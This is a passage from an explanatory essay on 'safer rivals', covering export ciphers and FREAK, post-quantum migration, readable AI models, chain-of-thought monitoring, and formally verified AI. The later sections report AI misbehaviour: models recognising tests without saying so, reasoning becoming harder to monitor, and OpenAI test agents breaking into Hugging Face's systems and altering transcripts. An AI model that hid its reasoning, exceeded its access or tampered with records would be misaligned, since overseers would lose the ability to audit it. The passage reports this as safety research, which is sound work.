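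The browser makers' deadline held while NIST's slipped, largely because the browser makers had more power to enforce theirs. NIST's rules bind federal agencies, but private websites could ignore them without losing visitors. A handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and a website that Chrome refused to load would lose much of its audience. Sandberg found that bans hold better when a single body decides and enforces them, and the browser makers come close to being one for the web. The same power lets these few companies decide which old phones still work.

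### The weak ciphers of the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, partly so that the NSA could keep reading foreign communications. Companies could generally export browsers only with secret keys of at most 40 bits and RSA keys of at most 512 bits. RSA is a method of exchanging keys and signing messages, and an attacker can break it by factoring a large number. Netscape, the leading browser maker, produced a version with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for export, and web servers had to support both.

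A French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of the 40-bit keys in 1995 after eight days of computing on borrowed machines. The US government dropped most of its export limits on encryption in 2000. By then the weak ciphers were part of ordinary software, and they stayed there because website owners saw no benefit in removing them and might have turned away visitors with old browsers.

In March 2015 researchers showed that continued support for 512-bit "export-grade" keys made connections between modern computers vulnerable, in an attack they named FREAK. When a browser connects to a website, it sends a list of the methods it supports and the server picks one. An attacker who controlled the network, for example in a café, could change the list to ask for an export-grade key, and the server would send one. Browsers should have refused a key they had not requested, but bugs in several, including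 Apple's Safari, caused them to accept it.

The attacker could factor the 512-bit number in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept the same export key until they restarted, so one calculation could expose many visitors. The browser and server checked at the end that nobody had altered the list, but they protected this check with the keys the attacker had just worked out. More than a third of encrypted websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable at first, including the NSA's. Two months later, researchers described Logjam, a similar attack on another export-grade method.

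The export limits may have done what officials wanted for a few years, since they weakened foreigners' communications. But the harm lasted much longer and affected Americans too. The weak ciphers were still around in 2015 because no one had the job of removing them.

FREAK shows why an old option stays dangerous after a better one is available. If a website accepts both a 128-bit and a 40-bit cipher, an eavesdropper who only records the traffic must break whichever cipher the two computers chose, normally the strong one. An attacker who can interfere with the negotiation may have to break only the weak one, trying 2^40 keys instead of 2^128. A strong default therefore protects against recording, but protecting against interference may require removing the weak cipher. A new solar farm saves some coal even if the coal plant next door stays open, but a new cipher may not protect against an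 active attacker at all while the old one remains available. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the web's main encryption protocol, left out the old options for this reason, and its servers sign the whole negotiation.

### Preparing for quantum computers

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that most computers use to exchange keys and sign messages. Quantum computers could also simulate molecules and help develop new materials, and nobody is seriously proposing to ban them. Instead, governments and companies are replacing the vulnerable methods in advance with "post-quantum" ones, which run on ordinary computers and should resist attacks from both ordinary and quantum computers. The AES cipher can stay because no practical quantum attack on it is known, according to Cloudflare's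 *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025).

The replacement has to start early, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a quantum computer is available. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the messages must stay secret, y the number of years the migration takes, and z the number of years until a capable machine exists. Some secrets will be exposed if

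x + y > z

Suppose messages must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 8 years, and a quantum computer that can break the old encryption arrives in 15. The last message sent under the old encryption, in year 8, must stay secret until year 18, so there are 10 + 8 − 15 = 3 years in which somebody could read messages that are still sensitive. Messages sent in the first five years stop being sensitive by the time the computer arrives, so only those sent in years 5 to 8 are exposed. An organisation that migrates its most sensitive data first can therefore avoid most of the damage without finishing any sooner.

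| Case | Secrecy needed (x) | Migration (y) | Capable machine (z) | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Migration as slow as SHA-1's | 10 | 12 | 15 | 7 |
| Machine arrives in 5 years | 10 | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Website signatures | 0 | 8 | 15 | None |
| Signatures checked by equipment that stays in use for 20 years | 0 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

A website's signature doesn't need to stay secure after the visit (its x is zero), because the browser checks it only then and forging it years later gains nothing. Replacing signatures therefore looks less urgent than replacing encryption, except in long-lived equipment. A satellite or car that accepts software updates signed with RSA may have the checking key fixed in its hardware. If the satellite or car is still in use when a quantum computer can break RSA, an attacker could sign a malicious update that it would accept.

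### The new standards and their deadlines

To prepare for the change, NIST announced another open competition in 2016, modeled on the one for AES. According to Cloudflare, cryptographers submitted 82 schemes. NIST selected four in 2022 and published three final standards in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two computers establish a shared key, while ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are for digital signatures.

The competition eliminated some schemes very late. In 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, with a weekend of computing on a laptop. Months later two other researchers broke SIKE, which NIST was still considering, in about an hour. Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web traffic in 2019, but they had combined it with an established elliptic-curve method. An attacker would have had to break both, so the failure of SIKE did not expose those connections.

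Most browsers now use the same kind of combination, with ML-KEM alongside the elliptic-curve method X25519. This keeps an old method in use without repeating the mistake of the export ciphers. Requiring both methods together means an attacker has to defeat the stronger one, whereas a website that accepts either may let the attacker choose the weaker. Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, notes that the combination needs more computing resources.

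Nobody knows when a capable quantum computer will exist. In a 2024 survey that Cloudflare cites, well over half of the experts gave at least even odds that one would break a 2048-bit RSA key within 15 years. Researchers then believed that this would take a machine with about 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google showed that better algorithms would cut this to under one million. If machines doubled in size every 18 months, that alone would bring the date forward by about six and a half years. Coker reported that by October 2026 Microsoft and other companies were warning that such a machine might arrive within five years. Demonstrations are still far from that point, and Cloudflare pointed out in late 2025 that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

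Governments have set end dates anyway. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST report by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), lays out the American schedule. NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030, meaning people may still use them at their own risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It will disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). A presidential order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), requires the most important federal systems to use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Australia's deadline is 2030, and Britain and the European Union have set dates up to 2035.

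Like the phase-out schedules for refrigerants, these dates matter most to manufacturers. A company that sells a machine with a ten-year working life in 2026 knows that its customers will still own it when the old methods become unacceptable. The American order also uses the government's buying power by calling for a rule that would require federal contractors to follow NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

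### Who has switched so far

Ordinary web traffic has moved fastest. Chrome turned on post-quantum key exchange by default for desktop computers in April 2024, and Apple did so in its 2025 operating systems. Cloudflare had already enabled it on its servers. In early 2024, post-quantum key exchange protected about 2% of connections to Cloudflare. By December 2026 it protected 73% of connections from people, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that the protected share of all requests, including automated ones, rose from 32% to 57% in a year.

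Encrypted pages took about ten years to become nearly universal. This change has been much quicker because website owners did not have to do anything. Browser makers control one end of the connection, and network companies like Cloudflare often control the other. Both update their software automatically, and probably few visitors have noticed the change.

Progress is slower where somebody else has to act. Cloudflare usually fetches pages over a second connection, from the website owner's server. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) reports that only about 15% of these servers could use the new key exchange in September 2026, when about 70% of browser traffic already did. This suggests that most owners have not updated their servers, although the two figures are not directly comparable, because the 15% counts every server equally, however many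 visitors it has.

Certificates have hardly begun to change, mainly because post-quantum signatures are so large. An elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes, while the smallest ML-DSA signature is 2,420. A visit to a website typically involves five signatures and two public keys, so a direct replacement would add about 14 kilobytes before the page could start to load. Cloudflare and Google are testing a design in which a certificate authority records many certificates in a shared log and signs the log once. Browsers fetch the signed record separately, and each website sends only a short proof that the record includes its certificate. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue such certificates by the end of March 2027, but it still needs Google's approval before Chrome will trust them.

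Long-lived equipment will probably be the last to switch. Cloudflare lists dishwashers, pacemakers and satellites among the products with vulnerable cryptography. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) points out that military command systems may run for decades. Browser makers cannot push updates to such equipment, and the buyer may have to replace the hardware.

### Old RSA keys in 2026

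A cryptographic method can stay in use long after its end date, as 1,024-bit RSA keys have. NIST stopped allowing federal agencies to sign with them after 2013, and browsers soon rejected certificates that used them. They remain in older devices and in email, where domain owners publish a key so that recipients can check who sent a message. A 2,048-bit key has to be split because it is too long for a single text string in the Domain Name System (DNS), and some owners have kept the shorter key instead.

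These keys are becoming easier to attack. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reported that in September 2026 a researcher at the AI company Anthropic used its Claude model and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit RSA number. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported that in November AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit signatures easier to forge and found an easier way to factor the keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure against these attacks, so the findings threaten only people who still use shorter keys more than a decade after the deadline for replacing them, and those who depend on these people.

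### A deadline that moved in a week

Mosca's inequality works just as well if z is the time until a mathematical discovery rather than the time until a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the methods.

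The NSA had told operators of classified systems to find and remove several unapproved methods, and cryptographers had to guess why. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already excluded those curves. Both recommend moving to the post-quantum standards faster. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for a complete migration from 2029 to 2027.

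The safer rival may not be safe either. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two days before the agencies' statement, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on these standards. The attack is purely theoretical, as it would take far more than 2^1000 operations (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). A panel of cryptographers who reviewed the work still advised organisations to combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

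Soghoian (2026) warns in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that a hurried migration will cost more than a planned one and could take down important systems. He reports that NIST will soon publish a more aggressive timetable, although it has not explained which methods are at risk. Hurst advises building systems that can change algorithms again without an outage. That takes little effort in a browser, which updates every few weeks, but the maker of a pacemaker or a satellite has to plan for it before the product leaves the factory.

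## AI models built to be understood

AES, the standard cipher, is a short list of steps that anyone can read and check for flaws. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. Its developers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and performs tasks well. They can look up every weight but don't know what most of them do. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist calls AI "grown more than designed" and compares the study of its inner workings to neuroscience (Pachocki, 2026).

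Developers can test an AI model in only some of the situations where it will be used, so a model can pass every test and still deceive people or break into computers later, harming people who never chose to use it. If people could understand how a model reaches its decisions, they might find such tendencies before its release. A model that could be understood this way and did the same work as an ordinary one would be a safer rival.

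### Why ordinary models are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through many layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number, its activation. After the last layer, the model computes a score for every possible next token and usually picks one with a high score.

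A person could follow a neural network's computation if each neuron stood for one thing, such as French text or an open bracket. But many neurons respond to a confusing mixture of things. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes one suspected cause, called superposition. In superposition, a network with more concepts than neurons approximates a much larger, tidier network by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

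### Explaining a model after training

Most researchers in this field take a finished model and try to explain it. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact, such as a user's occupation, from the model's activations. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a probe shows only that the model contains the information, which it may never use. They think most tools for explaining finished models share this weakness, because nobody trained the model to make the explanations valid.

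*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language. The method starts with two copies of the model to be explained. One learns to describe activations in writing, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. The researchers checked these findings with other techniques, because the training does not directly reward true descriptions.

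Such checks are necessary because an explanation can be convincing without describing anything the network has learned. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the usual statistical analysis falsely indicated that areas of its brain responded to human emotions.

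In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, methods for explaining a model after training are a safety technology rather than a substitute. Only a model that is readable from the start can replace an ordinary one, so only that kind of model is a safer rival in the full sense.

### Whether readable models have to be worse

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for building readable models. She argued that explaining opaque models perpetuates bad practice and that designers should make models interpretable in the first place. In the 2019 journal version, she called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. On data from Florida, three simple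 rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS.

Rudin also proposed that anyone who wants to use an opaque model for decisions that deeply affect lives should first have to prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), this rule would probably keep opaque models out of almost all such decisions. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions similarly put the burden of proof on those who want to use a restricted chemical.

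Her argument works well for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as a person's age. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, so there is a good chance that one is simple. Text is harder because a single token means little on its own, so the model has to build concepts from combinations of tokens. Nobody has found a short list of rules that can translate a novel or write a program. For language models, the question is how much ability a large network loses when developers constrain it to be readable.

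### Models that pass through named concepts

One design makes the model express its decision in concepts that people have named. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 as the concept bottleneck model. To identify a bird, for example, the model first estimates features such as wing colour and beak shape, and then chooses the species from those estimates alone:

x → c → y

Here x is the picture, c is the list of concepts and y is the answer. Training penalises wrong concepts as well as wrong answers, so people have to label each example with its concepts and its answer. In the simplest version, the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts, so anyone can see how much each one contributed.

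Language involves far too many concepts for people to list and label by hand. Guide Labs, an American company, tried to solve this with software that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion tokens of training text. The resulting language model, described in Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), has 8 billion weights and came out in February 2026. It combines the labelled concepts with about 100,000 more that it learned during training.

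Steerling-8B rebuilds its internal state h, just before it chooses a token, as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known concepts make up k, the discovered ones make up u, and ε is the remainder. The score for each token is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it also splits exactly into these parts. Suppose the score for "olive" is 5.0, of which the concept "Mediterranean cuisine" contributes 3.1, a discovered concept 1.2 and the remainder 0.7. Removing the cuisine concept lowers the score to 1.9, which makes "olive" about 22 times less likely relative to a word that the concept doesn't affect. Users can therefore suppress a topic without retraining the model.

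Concepts of both kinds supply more than 84% of the contributions to the scores. When Guide Labs removed the remainder, the model's results on several standard tests changed little. This is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't rely mainly on information outside the concept layer.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a summary of the technical report, compares the model with ordinary ones of similar size on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

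| Model | Training compute, relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. It compares less well with LLaDA, which scored ten points higher, mostly because of mathematics and general knowledge. Both are diffusion models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, and LLaDA used only about twice as much compute. The models also had different training data, so the table can't show how much of any gap is due to the concepts.

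Madsen and colleagues measured that loss in performance more directly. They trained similar models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of compute. The layer made predictions slightly worse, and the difference changed little as the models grew. The layer makes up 4% of the weights in a model with 8 billion and would make up less than 1% in the largest models. This is the best evidence so far that Rudin's claim can hold for language models. The claim still has to hold at a much larger scale, because the ordinary models in the table date from 2023 to early 2025 and are far less capable than the leading models of late 2026.

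Making Steerling-8B interpretable required little sacrifice, largely because only a small part of the model becomes readable. The concept layer comes after an ordinary opaque network, so it shows which concepts favoured a word but not how the network arrived at them. Most of the named concepts are also topics or tones, such as "gradient descent" or "clinical". These reveal little about a model's goals, which somebody who suspects it of deceiving users would need to know. Guide Labs itself says that the model is not fully transparent.

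A commenter in the forum thread *Steerling-8B* raised another doubt, that training the concepts to match their labels could make the model look interpretable even if those concepts had no real effect on its decisions. Removing a concept does change the scores, which partly addresses this doubt but doesn't prove that the concept's label is right. The numbers under "state elections" might also carry information about something else, which an inspector who trusted the label would miss.

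### Networks with most of their weights removed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole network readable. They trained transformers, the standard design for language models, with nearly every weight set to zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others and is less likely to mix concepts.

Training begins with an ordinary dense network, in which almost all the weights are nonzero. After every update, the program keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer, until only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. The models were trained only on Python code.

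The researchers then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right bracket to end a list. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could give the correct token a probability of about 86% while every other part stayed fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predicted code equally well.

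One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a piece of text in Python, where the closing mark must match the opening one. In an early layer, one neuron is active at any opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Several layers later, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. The model performs the task almost as well when the rest of the network is frozen, but fails when these parts are deleted.

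Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. They found that one model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause an error, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the researchers had found a flaw in ordinary models by studying a readable one.

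The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think the sparse models will probably never match leading models. Graphics processors work fastest on full blocks of numbers, so a network with scattered weights wastes most of their speed. Solar panels became cheaper by a similar factor, so the size of the gap alone doesn't rule out closing it. But solar was competing with coal power, which didn't improve nearly as fast, whereas better chips and training methods usually make dense models cheaper too.

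Larger sparse models can be both more capable and easier to understand than smaller ones. So far, though, it has been difficult to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the circuits for harder tasks are already messier. For example, the parts that count brackets have 283 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the parts that match quotation marks.

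The sparse models are therefore more promising as research tools than as rivals to commercial models. In an early experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's activations for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They suggest using the same method to study a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, which would help to explain ordinary models.

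Later studies differ on how much sparsity adds to interpretability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. But the research company Goodfire argued in autumn 2026 that ordinary neurons are also more readable than researchers had assumed. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model and increase its error by only 2.9%. If this holds for the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret, there is less reason to pay for sparse ones. However, a small increase in average error is only partly reassuring, because dangerous behaviour may occur in rare situations that hardly affect the average.

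### Reasoning in readable text

A more modest form of readability is already widely used. Most leading models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers adopted this mainly because it makes models better at hard problems, so they got the safety benefit without having to promote it.

The text is informative because the model relies on it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out a longer series of steps only by writing tokens and reading them back. Pachocki adds that OpenAI tries to base rewards only on the result of the reasoning. The model then has no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. Punishing bad thoughts might teach the model to stop writing them down while still acting on them.

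Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They warned that changes to training or model design could destroy this opportunity, and asked developers to consider that risk when making such changes. The group of 41 included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute.

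The main competing design has the model reason in internal vectors, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes anything, so more of the reasoning can happen in numbers that nobody can read. The safer design is the established one, and looped models compete with it by needing less computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. At those rates, a developer who keeps to the standard design needs two to ten times as much computing power for the same performance.

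Kahn's article covered reports that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Looping is a matter of degree, since every transformer does some reasoning internally and a larger one can do more between tokens. Several safety experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further and called for an industry standard to keep reasoning readable.

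Such a standard would need a way to measure readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from what it reads. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor.

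OpenAI also found that a smaller model given more time to reason could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing for each answer and was slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Developers can therefore make a model's reasoning somewhat easier to follow without inventing a new kind of model.

Those results were fairly encouraging, but later ones are less so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI released the model anyway because other tests showed it was less likely to evade security restrictions. Pachocki gives three reasons why monitoring has become harder. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other programs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models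 have also become better at controlling what they write, and they can solve more problems without writing anything.

A rule against internal-vector reasoning would remove one threat to readability, but the last two reasons would apply even if every company rejected looping. Written reasoning may reveal less as models become more capable, unlike solar panels, which did not become dirtier as they improved.

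### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had moved away from its original goal of fully explaining how neural networks work. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's new focus on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed focus partly because written reasoning may become less informative, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly, and partly because Anthropic has to investigate real cases of misbehaviour by its models. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

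People who explain models after training now mainly aim to detect particular problems. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text as a basis for monitors on its working systems, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Such tools can be very useful even if no one understands the whole model.

The decision makes a complete explanation of ordinary models look more distant, which strengthens the case for models that are readable from the start. Developers previously had little reason to pay for a readable model, because they could hope that researchers would one day explain ordinary ones completely. But the decision also directs skilled researchers towards tools for the models that companies already sell. Readable models already lag, and they could fall further behind, as in the economic model by Acemoglu and colleagues. Lindsey's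 reasons are largely about urgency, so the change is only weak evidence that full explanation is impossible.

### What "understood" has to mean, and who could check

A readable description makes a model safer only if the description is true. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives, as a scientist would test a hypothesis. A method fails that test if it explains a random network as convincingly as a trained one. An explanation is more likely to be true if it correctly predicts behaviour nobody has seen yet, as the explanation of the bracket circuit did with long lists.

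An explanation also has to cover enough of the model. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". As with the trials in Gans's model, how much we learn from an inspection that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of hiding a dangerous tendency, and an inspection that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The chance falls to about 0.6% if the inspection catches 95% of such tendencies, but only to about 9.5% if it catches 5%.

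A readable model counts as safer if inspectors would catch considerably more of its dangerous tendencies than they would in an ordinary model. Nobody has shown this for Steerling-8B or the sparse transformers. Researchers could test it by training flaws into both kinds of model and asking people who don't know the flaws to find them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with a single ordinary model, and AI agents investigated it more successfully with the team's translations than without them. The weakness of such tests is that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

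Outsiders can do this only if they have access to the model. Guide Labs has published the weights of Steerling-8B, and OpenAI those of its sparse transformers, so anyone can look for mistakes, as cryptographers did with the candidates for AES. Leading commercial models are usually closed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that investigators from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts to read, and the agents had altered parts of some of them. The investigators could not query the main model involved or examine its activations.

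Even with full access to a model, people can interpret only a limited amount of it. Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to interpret each circuit by hand, in small models doing simple tasks. They expect the circuits behind complex behaviour to be so large that other AI systems may have to interpret them. Inspectors would then need a reason to trust those systems. A mathematical proof about a model's behaviour would largely avoid this problem because a small, simple program can check it, but such proofs are possible only for properties that somebody can state exactly.

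## AI systems with proved limits, and AI that does not act

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a system meets a written specification. Engineers have used it mostly for ordinary software, whose instructions have exact meanings that can be used in a proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of how well AI models write verified programs, divides such a program into a specification, the code and the proof.

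Take a program that finds the largest number in a list. If the list is a₁, a₂, …, aₙ and the answer is m, the specification is

m ≥ aᵢ for every i, and m = aⱼ for some j

The program stores the first number as m, then reads the others one by one and replaces m whenever it meets a larger number. The proof shows that m is always the largest number read so far. This is true after the first number. If it is true after k numbers, it is also true after the next one, because the program replaces m exactly when the new number is larger. It is therefore true when the program has read the whole list. A proof-checking program confirms every step. The proof covers every possible list, including those that even a million tests would miss.

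A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification may allow wrong answers. If a specification for finding the largest number in a list doesn't require the answer to be in the list, a program could add one to the largest number and still pass. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification, which requires only that the answer is not negative. A program verified against it could return 0 for the numbers 5, 3 and 7.

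### Guaranteed safe AI

Large language models are much harder to verify. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular program for testing software, said that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools. There is also often no exact property to prove, because nobody can write "never give harmful advice" as a statement about numbers.

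*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way around the first problem, in which the AI can stay opaque if a separate system checks its proposed actions. A world model predicts the effects of an action, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the action meets the specification according to the world model. Sometimes the verifier can prove only that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

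Suppose an AI helps run an electricity grid. The world model could be a set of equations for power flow, and the specification could be that no line may carry more than its rated load. The AI proposes a change to the output of several power stations, and the system carries it out only if the verifier can prove that no line would overload.

Each part is hard to build outside such well-understood settings. Engineers already have good models of aircraft, but a model of how people respond to an AI might have to be as complicated as the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could list everything a person might plausibly do, and the verifier could require the action to be safe in every case. A verifier this cautious may reject many useful actions.

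Specifications are easy to write for some dangers, such as collisions between robots. Harmful advice is harder to specify, because whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A designer can use something measurable in place of harm, but a capable AI may then find actions that score well on the measure and still hurt people.

Producing proofs for the verifier has traditionally taken a lot of expert labour. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines of code whose design and proof took about 20 person-years. Checking a finished proof is much easier, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

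### A proof about the model is not a proof about the world

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this design does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the loss of confidence. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least

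(1 − ε)^n

If ε is one in 1,000, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest verifying an AI for a limited time and then verifying it again. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two differ.

They also reply that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit, so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. They add that any AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans must predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This is less reassuring, because the AI's knowledge of the world may be as hard to read as the rest of it, and that knowledge may become good enough only when the AI is already dangerous.

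Narrower guarantees avoid much of this difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines for making DNA that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Biologists would supply a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine never makes anything on it, so nobody would have to simulate a human body. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a broader proposal, under which the machines would have to prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks that would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The narrower guarantee still has weaknesses, because the list could miss a dangerous sequence and an attacker could tamper with the hardware.

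Their other examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right password, and AI chips that work only in certain places or that an operator can switch off remotely. They argue that such partial successes would be useful even if the larger plan failed. The argument is convincing for break-ins and theft, but the approach offers little protection against a chatbot that manipulates its users, and its supporters accept that it does not suit chatbots.

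### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 paper, and should finish at the end of 2027. The original plan was to use advanced AI in important industries under mathematical guarantees, which was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams were working on the applications by April 2025.

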